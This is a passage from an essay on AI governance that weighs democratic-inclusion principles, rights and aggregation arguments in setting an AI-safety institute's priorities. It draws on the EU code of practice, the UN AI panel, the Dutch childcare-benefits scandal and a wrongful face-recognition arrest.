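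Goodin does not expect a world electorate soon. In a 2007 article, he suggests that international law could instead compensate people for decisions that affected their interests. A data worker could then claim damages for such a decision but would not get to vote on it.

People can also have weaker kinds of influence than a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak at a council meeting, membership of a union, and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. They add that the principle can serve modestly as a "tripwire", meaning that somebody should investigate when a decision hurts people who had no influence over it. An institute can't poll everyone in the world before it assigns an engineer, but it could publish a list of the groups its plan affects and say how it heard from each.

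### Only those bound by the law

The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*. In its basic version, a person should have a part in a democratic decision if and only if she is subject to it (Andrić 2020, *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*). The usual reason is that governments force people to obey and owe them a justification for doing so. A foreign fisherman may lose money because of the quota, but the government does not force him to obey it, so on this principle he should have no part in setting it.

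This rule keeps the electorate to a manageable size, but it gives an odd result for AI. Suppose a country requires every company that sells models there to test them first. The law binds a developer in California but not a data worker in Nairobi, even if the developer responds by giving her twice as much violent text to label. Read literally, the rule gives the head of the company a better claim to a say than the worker.

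Its defenders can narrow it to people who live under a state's authority for the long term. Tourists must obey the road rules of a country they visit, but hardly anyone thinks they should vote there. This narrower version would exclude the foreign executive, but it still wouldn't include the data worker.

### Voice in proportion to stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, rather than equal for everyone who has a say. Equal votes suit a general election because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Where stakes differ, equal votes can let a majority who barely care impose a large loss on a minority.

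Suppose 100 people vote on whether a benefits agency should suspend faulty software. Suspending it would cause sixty taxpayers to lose 1 unit of well-being each and forty claimants to gain 5 each. With equal votes, the software stays in use by 60 to 40. Weighting each vote in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose reverses the result, and the claimants win by 200 to 60.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version. In a choice between options *x* and *y*, person *i*'s vote has the weight

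|*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|

where *I*ᵢ(*x*) measures how well *x* serves her interests, and *f* is a function that flattens as people become better off. If *f* is the square root, a fall from 16 to 9 has the same weight as a fall from 100 to 81, so a poor person's loss of 7 counts as much as a rich person's loss of 19. When everyone votes for the option that serves her own interests, the winner is always the option with the larger sum of *f*(*I*ᵢ). The proof is short. The weights on each side add up to that side's total gain, so the heavier side is the one with more to gain.

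Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed even when the stakes can be measured, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they would prefer.

The theorem implies that this version of the representation standard is close to the expected-harm standard. The $2 million benefits audit prevented $10,000 of harm for each of 1,000 claimants. If $2 million of safety work prevented the same total in expected harm, that would be about 3 cents for each of some 330 million Americans. A claimant's vote would weigh about 330,000 times as much as another American's, but the vote would be a tie if *f* gave no extra weight to the badly off. Stake-weighted voice differs from adding up the harms when it favours the badly off, when people vote on something other than their interests, or when some of them are missing from the vote.

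Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by how well people's lives go, so a developer's lost profit counts only to the extent that it makes someone's life worse. Like Estlund, they deny that expertise entitles anyone to extra formal power. An engineer may still influence other voters by giving them reasons, which they judge for themselves.

The table applies the three rules to a parliament deciding whether a new law should prioritize audits of benefits software or tests of large models.

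| Person | If everyone possibly affected has a say | If only those bound have a say | If voice follows stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data worker in Nairobi | Included | Excluded | Large share if model tests would change her work, otherwise small |
| Benefits claimant | Included | Included as a resident | Very large share on audits, ordinary share on model tests |
| Head of a foreign AI developer | Included | Included on a literal reading, excluded if only long-term residents count | Modest share, with nothing extra for expertise |
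| Person born in 2100 | Included through a guardian | Excluded for now, though the law may bind her later | Possibly large share, held by trustees |

The last row is the most difficult. Goodin compares future people to young heirs, whose guardians need to know what is good for them and care enough to act on it. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that distant generations need a guardian, because present people can't affect them in the relevant sense. A familiar argument for this kind of view is that a large policy change alters who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who live under its results would otherwise not have existed.

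If future people do count, their trustees could outvote everyone else. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, trustees with one share per future life would hold more than 99.9999% of the votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by making the electorate as a whole the trustee for future generations. But if every voter's share grows by the same proportion, results change only if voters choose to consider the future.

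### A seat and its limits

People may agree that data workers need to be represented but disagree about what makes someone their representative. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. A human-rights lawyer may *speak for* data workers by pressing for what is good for them. A former data worker *resembles* them. A union official they elected *answers to* them, because they can vote her out. The lawyer may never have done the job, the former worker may have views that few colleagues share, and the official may be bad at arguing their case.

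Any of the three can also sit on a board without influencing its decisions. The chair may have settled the agenda before the meeting, or the main negotiation may take place elsewhere. The board member may be giving up a day's pay to comment on 100 pages that a company's lawyers have studied for a week. Fung and Gray note that several theorists would therefore apply the all-affected principle to agendas, time, money and information as well as to formal decisions.

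Researchers have found the same problem in the design of AI systems. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, distinguishes participation that improves a model's performance, participation that improves the design process, and participation in which a community explores what it wants. One of its cases is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days to build speech recognition for the Māori language. The community kept control of the recordings when outside companies wanted them. In an ordinary data-collection drive, the same volunteers could have read the same sentences and had no say in how anyone used the recordings.

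Mona Sloane and colleagues are harsher in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first posted in 2020. They point out that vast numbers of people already take part in AI by labelling images and solving the puzzles websites use to block bots, mostly without credit or control. They call it *participation-washing* when an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fair. Brief consultations are particularly prone to this because the organisation chooses whom to ask and can ignore the answers. Sloane and colleagues prefer long-term relationships in which participants share power. This is a good but demanding test for an institute's advisory board too. A board that meets twice a year can still catch a mistake, and it exists for show only if its advice never had a chance of changing the plan.

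### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act set general duties for companies that develop general-purpose models and left much of the detail to a code of practice. A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups and published three drafts for comment before the final version of July 2025.

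Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave big technology companies privileged access while campaigners and smaller firms had far fewer chances to make their case. Whether the workshops were justified depends on which of the three rules is applied. Only developers have to carry out the code's commitments, so they have a special claim to be heard under the all-subjected principle. Under the all-affected principle, they have no better claim than anyone their models might harm. If people should have a say in proportion to their stake, the workshops were justified for learning what was technically feasible, but not for bargaining over which harms matter.

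The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the "systemic risks" that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that narrowing an agreed law through a code was undemocratic. In the final version, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, so the critics recovered some of what they had lost.

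It is much harder to say who caused the shift. Developers had a motive to shorten the list and better access to the chairs. But the chairs also had a legal reason to treat discrimination separately, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, simple models can discriminate too. Many AI safety researchers also took part, and they had their own reasons to put weapons and loss of control first. Developers also didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

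The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of whether the process met the standard. A job applicant whom a model had screened out because of her race had, at best, a campaign group to speak for her among a thousand other participants, and the risk that mattered most to her was removed from the compulsory list.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The United Nations has tried to include countries that have little part in EU or US decisions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. About 70 of the 193 member states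 cast no recorded vote.

The UN's scientific panel on AI does well on resemblance, at least across countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two members from the United States and others from Senegal, Uganda, Pakistan and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. But members serve in a personal capacity, so the Ugandan member doesn't answer to Ugandans. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute behind this arrangement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies from influencing the panel,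 yet four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States.

Scientists who answer to a minister may soften findings that embarrass the government, but without that accountability they can ignore the problems that people at home care about most. The panel's job is to summarise research, which favours independence, but the case for independence is weaker when members choose which problems deserve a chapter.

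The UN scientific panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. A government that starts from this definition could easily overlook data workers when it lists the people AI affects. Forty experts from many countries agreed on the definition, so geographical variety evidently didn't prevent the omission.

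The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Giving each participant one minute to speak would have taken 70 hours. But APC, a civil-society network, gave a keynote address in the part of the meeting meant for governments (APC 2026).

Wider participation did draw attention to a different problem, the lack of access to AI. EJIL: Talk! finds that the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's and Türkiye's statements did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The recurring theme was universal access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive,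 beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also stressed at the opening ceremony that billions of people still lack access. Access barely features in the dispute over whether to prioritize weapons tests or hiring audits, perhaps because most people in that dispute already have it.

So far the dialogue has changed what governments discuss more than what they do. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that in September, governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027. Delegates in Geneva spoke for governments. When a government leaves human rights out of its statement, the omission may reflect what its citizens want or show why they need someone else to speak for them.

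### Who turns up, and for whom?

Open invitations favour people who are already organised. An AI company can pay staff to attend every workshop. A claimant may not even know that software stopped her payments, and nobody travels to a meeting to protect a 3-cent stake in preventing catastrophe. Even complaints about this imbalance tend to come from well-connected people. In *Responsible AI Governance*, Kiden, Stahl, Townsend and colleagues (2024) told a UN advisory body that industry and big technology companies had dominated consultations and sidelined the wider community. They based their submission on 13 survey responses and a video call with 20 people, drawn from academia and industry. Their complaint may well be right, but claimants and data workers had little part in it.

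Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the extra leverage of a well-organised group as illegitimate, along with bribes and threats. They admit that a free society can't ban association, so a public body has to offset that leverage. It could pay people for their time, give them their own technical adviser and choose some members by lottery from lists of claimants or job applicants. These measures work better for people the body can identify. It can't list the people a future pathogen would kill, but a lottery among all residents would come fairly close to drawing from such a list.

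Representatives' priorities may also differ from those of the people they represent. A data workers' union might campaign for higher pay when its members care more about treatment for trauma, and a civil-rights group might choose a case that would set a precedent over one that would help more claimants. Elections and surveys of members can reduce these differences. Some differences are defensible, though, because a representative who has studied a problem for a year ought to know things that her members don't. She should be able to explain to them why her priorities differ, and they should be able to replace her if she fails to convince them.

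Representation also depends on how many seats each group gets. An institute's board with one seat each for developers, academics, claimants and the general public gives a few companies the same voice as millions of people, even though it looks balanced. Allocating seats by stakes alone raises a different worry, because someone with a great deal at stake in every decision would get more power than her neighbours in all of them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone has the same total voting power and decides how to divide it across issues. A claimant could put most of hers towards benefits software and a parent towards chatbots for children, without anyone having to measure their stakes. The drawback is that someone whom AI harms in her job, her benefits and her neighbourhood has to split her votes among three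 problems, while a luckier person can use them all on one.

A more basic doubt is whether these people need a say. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) criticises both sides of the debate over inclusion for treating democracy as an ultimate value. A claimant might gladly give up her seat on a board for software that works. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer partly by appealing to autonomy and respect. Other people are poor judges of her interests, and even when they judge well, they treat her as someone to be managed if they decide without her.

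### Capture by exclusion

Under this standard, a special interest captures a body when it deliberately keeps affected people out of a decision, or makes their presence useless, and so moves the body's priorities towards its own. The benchmark is the priority those people would have helped to set with the voice they were due, so a critic must say how much voice they were due. A critic who thinks only those bound by a rule deserve a say will find little wrong with the developers' workshops in Brussels. There is a better case against the workshops if people's voice should depend on how much they have at stake, but the critic would still need evidence that developers used their access to demote discrimination, and that the risk would have stayed on the compulsory list if job applicants had been properly heard.

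Broader representation can correct a priority even when total expected harm rises. Suppose the institute's board consists of engineers and security officials, and it has assigned thirty of the institute's forty engineers to weapons tests. The institute adds benefits claimants, job applicants and data workers to the board and pays them to attend. After a year of argument, the new board moves ten engineers from weapons tests to audits, and the director estimates that this will prevent slightly less harm than the tests would have. The move is a mistake by the expected-harm standard, but it can be a correction by the representation standard, because the old board had made other people live with the consequences of its choice without asking them.

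The director's estimate still matters. By Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, if everyone affected had voted by their own interests and the votes had been weighted correctly, the board would have chosen the option with the least total harm unless it gave priority to the badly off. A large rise in expected harm therefore suggests that some affected people were left out, most likely the many who each have a small stake in preventing an attack. The institute could add twenty residents chosen by lottery and ask the board to decide again.

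## Do people already harmed by AI have a prior claim?

A board on which everyone affected has a fair voice can still vote to leave a wronged claimant without a remedy. Under the representation standard, she has little to object to, because she had a fair voice in the decision. Under the rights standard, she still has a complaint, because what the state owes her does not depend on how many other people would gain if it spent the money elsewhere.

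### Two cases with known victims

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents, according to an early count, of childcare benefit fraud. It could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Parents lost homes and jobs. Child protection authorities placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, though nobody has established how often the debts were the reason.

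From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to pick applications for officials to check by hand. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and showed officials a high score without the reasons for it. The software was only part of the cause, because officials also read the benefits law as all or nothing, so a small error could cost a family its entire benefit. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It offered each wronged parent at least €30,000 and has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims. Many of them waited years for a full settlement.

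In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. Face-recognition software had matched an old driving-licence photo of him to blurred footage of a shoplifter. The police held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result.

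In both cases a public body wronged identifiable people. Engineers can do little about the payments, but they can find out who else a faulty system has harmed and stop it from harming more people.

### A ban, a priority or a weight

Someone who says that these people come first may be defending a ban, an absolute priority or an extra weight.

Under the *ban*, a public body may not violate anyone's rights to produce larger benefits for others. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that a government can't justify violating one merely by showing that society as a whole would be better off. Detroit therefore could not defend Williams's arrest by citing how many shoplifters it had caught with the software. Dworkin accepted that a government may override a right when doing so would protect other people's rights or prevent a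 catastrophe.

The ban gives very little guidance on how to divide a budget. The director of the institute with forty engineers could put all of them on weapons tests, as long as the institute did not itself violate anyone's rights, for instance by using stolen medical records in the tests. If a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts off claimants, the agency, not the institute, has violated their rights.

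*Absolute priority* requires a body to stop and remedy violations before it spends on anything else. Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) explains why the director can't leave the claimants to the agency. Shue called rights to physical security, subsistence and certain liberties basic because nobody can enjoy any other right without them. Each creates duties to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from being deprived by others, and to aid those already deprived. A state that harms nobody has met only the first of these duties. If helping the people whom software has left without money for food takes thirty engineers, the director has ten left for everything else, and if it takes forty or more, she has none.

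With an *extra weight*, a violation counts for more than an equal harm that violates no right, but enough other harm can still outweigh it. The $2 million benefits audit prevented $5 of harm per dollar spent. If violations count ten times as much as other harms, that becomes $50. At a 10% risk of AI catastrophe this century, $10 billion of safety work would then have to remove about 9% of the risk to match the audit, compared with 0.9% without the weight. At a 1% risk, it would have to remove nearly all of the risk. The weight can therefore determine how the budget is spent, and nobody has a good method for choosing it. Orwat and colleagues also object that putting violations on a numerical scale suggests a government may set a right aside by some percentage.

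European law protects some rights more strongly than others. As Orwat and colleagues explain, a government may never balance human dignity against other aims, but it may limit many other rights if the limit is set out in law, necessary and proportionate. A public body that follows this law has to know which right was violated before it can say how much priority the victim gets.

### Why not add the claims up?

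Absolute priority can seem too rigid when the same money would help far more people a little. Its defenders often reply that many small benefits don't add up to one large claim.

The best-known argument for a prior claim comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* sets out two limits on the reasons for rejecting a principle. People may object only to what the principle does to them, not to its effect on total welfare. Each person's complaint must also be compared with others individually, so the complaints of a hundred people with headaches can't be added together to outweigh that of one person who would die.

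In Scanlon's example, fallen equipment has trapped a technician at a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do it however many millions are watching. No viewer would suffer anything close to what the technician suffers, and nobody experiences the sum of the viewers' disappointments.

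But if numbers never matter, a hospital would have to save one person from death rather than any number of people from paraplegia. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a middle rule, on which a weaker claim counts only if its holder, caring about herself as much as morality allows, could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, because a person may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but no number of headaches can, because she may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, in which 64% gave this pair of answers and only 4% said that enough cases of either could outweigh a death. He warns that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented.

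Under Voorhoeve's rule, a thousand taxpayers who would each save a euro have no claim against a mother who has lost her income. Fifty parents who each lost half as much probably do, so the institute could help them before her. The rule is awkward because a claim can stop counting when someone with a much stronger one is added, and this can change how the other claims rank. Patrick Tomlin argues that such rules are inconsistent, and Mann tries to answer him in *The relevance view*.

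### Known victims and unknown ones

The strength of a claim can also depend on whether we judge it before or after we know who will be harmed. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) adapts a case from Norman Daniels. Bernard is dying and needs all five available doses of a medicine. Five other people each need one dose as a vaccine, and without it exactly one of them will die, but nobody knows which. Bernard is an *identified* victim and the unlucky one of the five is a *statistical* victim. Beforehand, Bernard faces near-certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk, so his complaint is the strongest. If we judge by the outcome instead, the complaints are equal because one person dies either way.

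*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) describes a case in which judging a choice beforehand and judging it afterwards lead to opposite conclusions. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. A safe vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. A risky one would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. Beforehand, every child has better prospects with the risky vaccine. Afterwards, about 1,000 children are dead, and each has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp would have. Frick favours judging beforehand, because the choice can then be justified to every child, but does not think this is all that morality requires.

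The same reversal can happen in AI work. Suppose an engineer has time for only one of two jobs. She can show that a face-recognition match is wrong and spare a man 30 hours in a cell, or she can fix a model flaw that exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. If she leaves the flaw, the expected number of deaths is ten, so adding up the harms favours fixing it. The table shows what she should do if she compares complaints one at a time.

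| How the risk is spread | Judged before the outcome | Judged by the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk is separate | Free the man | Fix the flaw |
| Either all ten million die or nobody does | Free the man | Free the man |

A one-in-a-million risk of death shortens the life expectancy of someone with forty years to live by about 21 minutes, much less than 30 hours in a cell, which explains the middle column. If the risks are independent, though, the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000, and a death is a far stronger complaint than 30 hours in a cell. If the risk is shared, ten million people could have a complaint of death, but the chance of that is only one in a million.

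Curran reaches the same verdict on a shared risk even when much more is at stake. A donor can save ten dying patients or pay for AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but Curran argues that anyone who refuses to add up claims must choose the patients. She thinks Voorhoeve's rule doesn't help the 100 million, because risks that small are irrelevant beside a near-certain death. A passer-by has to cross the road to help a choking child, despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car.

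The top row of the table counts heavily against judging only beforehand, since few people would let ten strangers die to spare one man 30 hours in a cell. Judging beforehand also makes compensation hard to explain, because each Dutch parent might have accepted strict fraud checks in return for lower taxes if the risk of a false accusation was small enough. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it can't explain why the people who turn out to be unlucky should get a reasonable payment. Zameska defends known victims differently in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, arguing that only actual people can have complaints, so complaints that we know belong to someone come before complaints that may belong to nobody. This argument favours the detained man most clearly when the risk is shared.

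### Duties that residents cannot invoke

Giving priority to known victims does little for people who can't find out that AI has harmed them. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined what people in North Carolina can do when the state uses AI in decisions about them. They analysed 49 documents from 19 states, including 31 documents from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI.

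A state framework from August 2025 directs agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and to notify people whom the systems may affect, but it says it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state. If an agency fails to notify a claimant, she depends on higher officials to enforce the duty. The state's AI roadmap of July 2026 is only advisory. It recommends a public feedback channel by December 2026, disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027 and liaison staff to take up concerns by December 2027. As of September 2026, Gaikwad and colleagues had found no AI-specific right in force to challenge or correct a state decision. In April 2025 the federal government dropped a year-old requirement that its agencies notify people and let them opt out, although it kept appeals and human oversight.

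North Carolina's benefits claimants can still appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing and then the courts. But a claimant who doesn't know that software played a part has little reason to question it, and the Dutch parents' case shows that a right to go to court can fail for years. Gaikwad and colleagues do not show that the state's systems have harmed anyone. If the systems have, the victims may be missing from the figures a director would use to set priorities.

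Limited staff and money partly explain the gap. One council member said that the roadmap "has recommendations, the budget has mandates". An existing office can compile an inventory as part of its routine work, but a complaints process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing.

### Campaigners for present victims

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models.

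All four objected to the letter. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they called the harms of AI "real and present", blamed the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell gave the moral argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

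Their view of the technology has held up less well than their moral claim. They treated AI with "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, and two years later AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But someone can expect AI to become extremely capable and still think that the people it has already harmed should come first.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a broader case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously and say that future people matter, but they object to calculations in which even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs every present concern, partly because the probabilities come from polls of experts rather than observed frequencies. They write that violations of basic rights "cannot simply be outweighed by benefits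 elsewhere", which fits the ban or absolute priority better than an extra weight. They also want safeguards for an uncertain future, but absolute priority might never leave money for those, and they don't say how to divide a budget between protecting basic rights now and preparing for that future.

Loi and colleagues add that human rights violations could themselves lead to disaster by eroding democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats. This may be true, but it is an argument about consequences, so it would support putting other work ahead of protecting rights if that work prevented disasters more effectively. They also argue that longtermism suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their business. The industry's lobbying against New York's RAISE Act, a law about catastrophic risk, is evidence against this.

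### Catastrophe as a violation of rights

An attack with an engineered pathogen would violate its victims' rights, just as Williams's wrongful arrest violated his. Physical security is one of Shue's basic rights, and the duty to protect people applies before anyone attacks them. Shue's view therefore supports giving basic rights absolute priority, but it doesn't support giving audits absolute priority over weapons tests. However, he limited the duty to what he called standard threats, because no society can guard against everything. An attack planned with an AI model was not a standard threat in 1980, and people who disagree about the forecasts will disagree about whether it is one now. Any extra weight given to rights violations would also apply to murders by pathogen, so audits would lose much of their advantage.

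One reply is that the state has a special duty to repair its own wrongs. The Dutch government owed the parents more than it would have owed flood victims, because its own officials had ruined them. This seems right, but the duty falls on the wrongdoer. Detroit had to pay Williams, not a national institute that had nothing to do with his arrest. The strongest prior claims may therefore be against others, which would leave the institute's forty engineers free for other work. A government that pays for everything out of the same taxes can't avoid the conflict so easily.

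Absolute priority would also keep a government from ever paying for prevention, because a large country will always have someone still waiting for a remedy after an automated system violated their rights. Curran describes an extreme case in which a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or save one patient, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but if the government may not add up people's claims, it must save Donald, whether we judge beforehand or by the outcome. Curran admits that this is hard to accept.

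She suggests judging whole programmes instead of single projects. Protecting one city probably changes nothing, but a government that protected 5,000 places against separate risks of this size would have about a 92% chance of preventing at least one disaster. It could then tell Donald that it almost certainly saved other people's lives. But a useless project could go unnoticed in a good programme. Curran also doubts that the argument extends to the distant future, because each project changes the probabilities so little that a programme would need impossibly many.

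She also suggests asking why the chance of saving anyone is small. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, so over a long enough period they will almost certainly save someone. Attempts to shape the distant future have a small chance of success because we don't know whether they work, and that chance doesn't grow with time. Some AI safety work could pass this test. If safety tests reliably catch dangerous AI answers about weapons, and enough criminals seek such answers over the years, the tests will probably stop one of them. Research that might make some system slightly safer a thousand years from now would fail.

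### Complaints from people not yet born

Curran grants, for the sake of argument, that future people can complain just as present people can. But she argues that their complaints are weak, because almost nothing we do now makes much difference to the prospects of any one person in the distant future. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives don't change this if complaints may not be added together. Curran's reasoning allows long-term projects that are likely to work and bring each person a large benefit, but she expects few to qualify.

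Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have rights against us because they will probably exist. If we spend money on trivial comforts instead of slowing climate change, we wrong them today, even if a later generation repairs the damage. But Floris thinks their rights are weaker than ours for now, because we care about someone who will probably be a person only because we care about persons, so being one matters more. A future person's claim to a liveable climate can still override our claim to small luxuries. But if the money would otherwise feed people who are hungry now, and the interests are equally weighty, the hungry people have priority.

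This account gives present victims a prior claim without ignoring the future, though Floris's argument for it is not conclusive. If one thing gets its value from another, that may explain why we care about the first without showing that it matters less. The account also fits climate change better than extinction, since extinction would leave no future people to complain about the conditions they inherit.

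Longtermists can answer that the stakes are too high for such distinctions. Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, rejects Greaves and MacAskill's argument that we ought to choose whatever is best for the far future when enough value is at stake. Mogensen argues that an outcome can be vastly better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* replies that the principle is more modest, applying only where no serious constraint forbids the act and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. A longtermist who accepts that limit can agree never to violate a present person's rights for the sake of the future, but she still can't accept that every remedy for a present violation comes before work on preventing extinction.

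### Who benefits when a wrong goes unremedied?

Suppose the institute's auditors discover that a company's face-recognition software has led to more arrests like Williams's. Before they can report this, the company persuades the director to move all ten auditors to weapons tests. A critic who believes in absolute priority would call this capture even if the tests save lives, because the company deliberately kept the institute from helping people whose rights had been violated. A critic who only gives violations extra weight would also have to show that the tests prevent too little harm to make up for not helping those people. A critic who accepts only the ban would instead ask whether the company got the police to keep using software they knew caused wrongful arrests.

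Where a court or a statute has already established that someone's rights were violated, a critic can say what policy should have done without a forecast. That makes capture easier to prove than under the expected-harm or longtermist standards, but the critic must still show that a special interest caused the failure on purpose. Mitchell came close to alleging capture when she told Reuters that the pause letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor. To prove it, she would have to show that those supporters intended regulators to neglect present victims, and that regulators did so. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of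 access, but it doesn't show that anyone's rights went unprotected as a result.

The Dutch scandal was probably not a case of capture. In 2013, news that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits caused an uproar, and politicians demanded a harder line on fraud. Officials took that line, and judges let them. The policy that deprived the parents of their rights was popular, and no company was steering it.

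## Can one shift be capture by one standard and a correction by another?

No company steered the policy that ruined the Dutch parents. Conversely, companies can push hard for a change that turns out to save lives. A hypothetical agency illustrates how the five standards lead to different judgments of such a change.

The agency has 100 staff, and the law lets its director decide what they work on. Thirty of them investigate complaints about discriminatory automated decisions, such as software that rejects tenants because of their ethnicity, and they prevent 300 serious violations a year. The director then invites only AI developers to a closed consultation, where they urge her to test models for catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone spread a pathogen. She moves all 30 investigators to that work and publishes no reasons. Their tests lower the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill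 10 million people by one in a million.

### Five verdicts on the same move

A one-in-a-million chance each year of 10 million deaths is 10 expected deaths a year. The director has stopped preventing 300 violations to prevent those 10 deaths, so on the expected-harm standard she was right if a death outweighs 30 violations. One way to compare them is by healthy years of life lost. If each person killed would lose 40 healthy years, the two harms are equal when each victim of a violation loses a year and four months. A tenant who finds another flat within weeks loses far less than that, but a parent who loses her home and custody of her children may lose more. If the average violation takes half a healthy year from its victim, the move gives up 150 years and gains 400.

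This verdict also depends on how much the tests lower the chance of disaster. If they lower it by only one in 3 million, they save 133 healthy years, and the move does more harm than good. Nobody could measure the difference between one in a million and one in 3 million.

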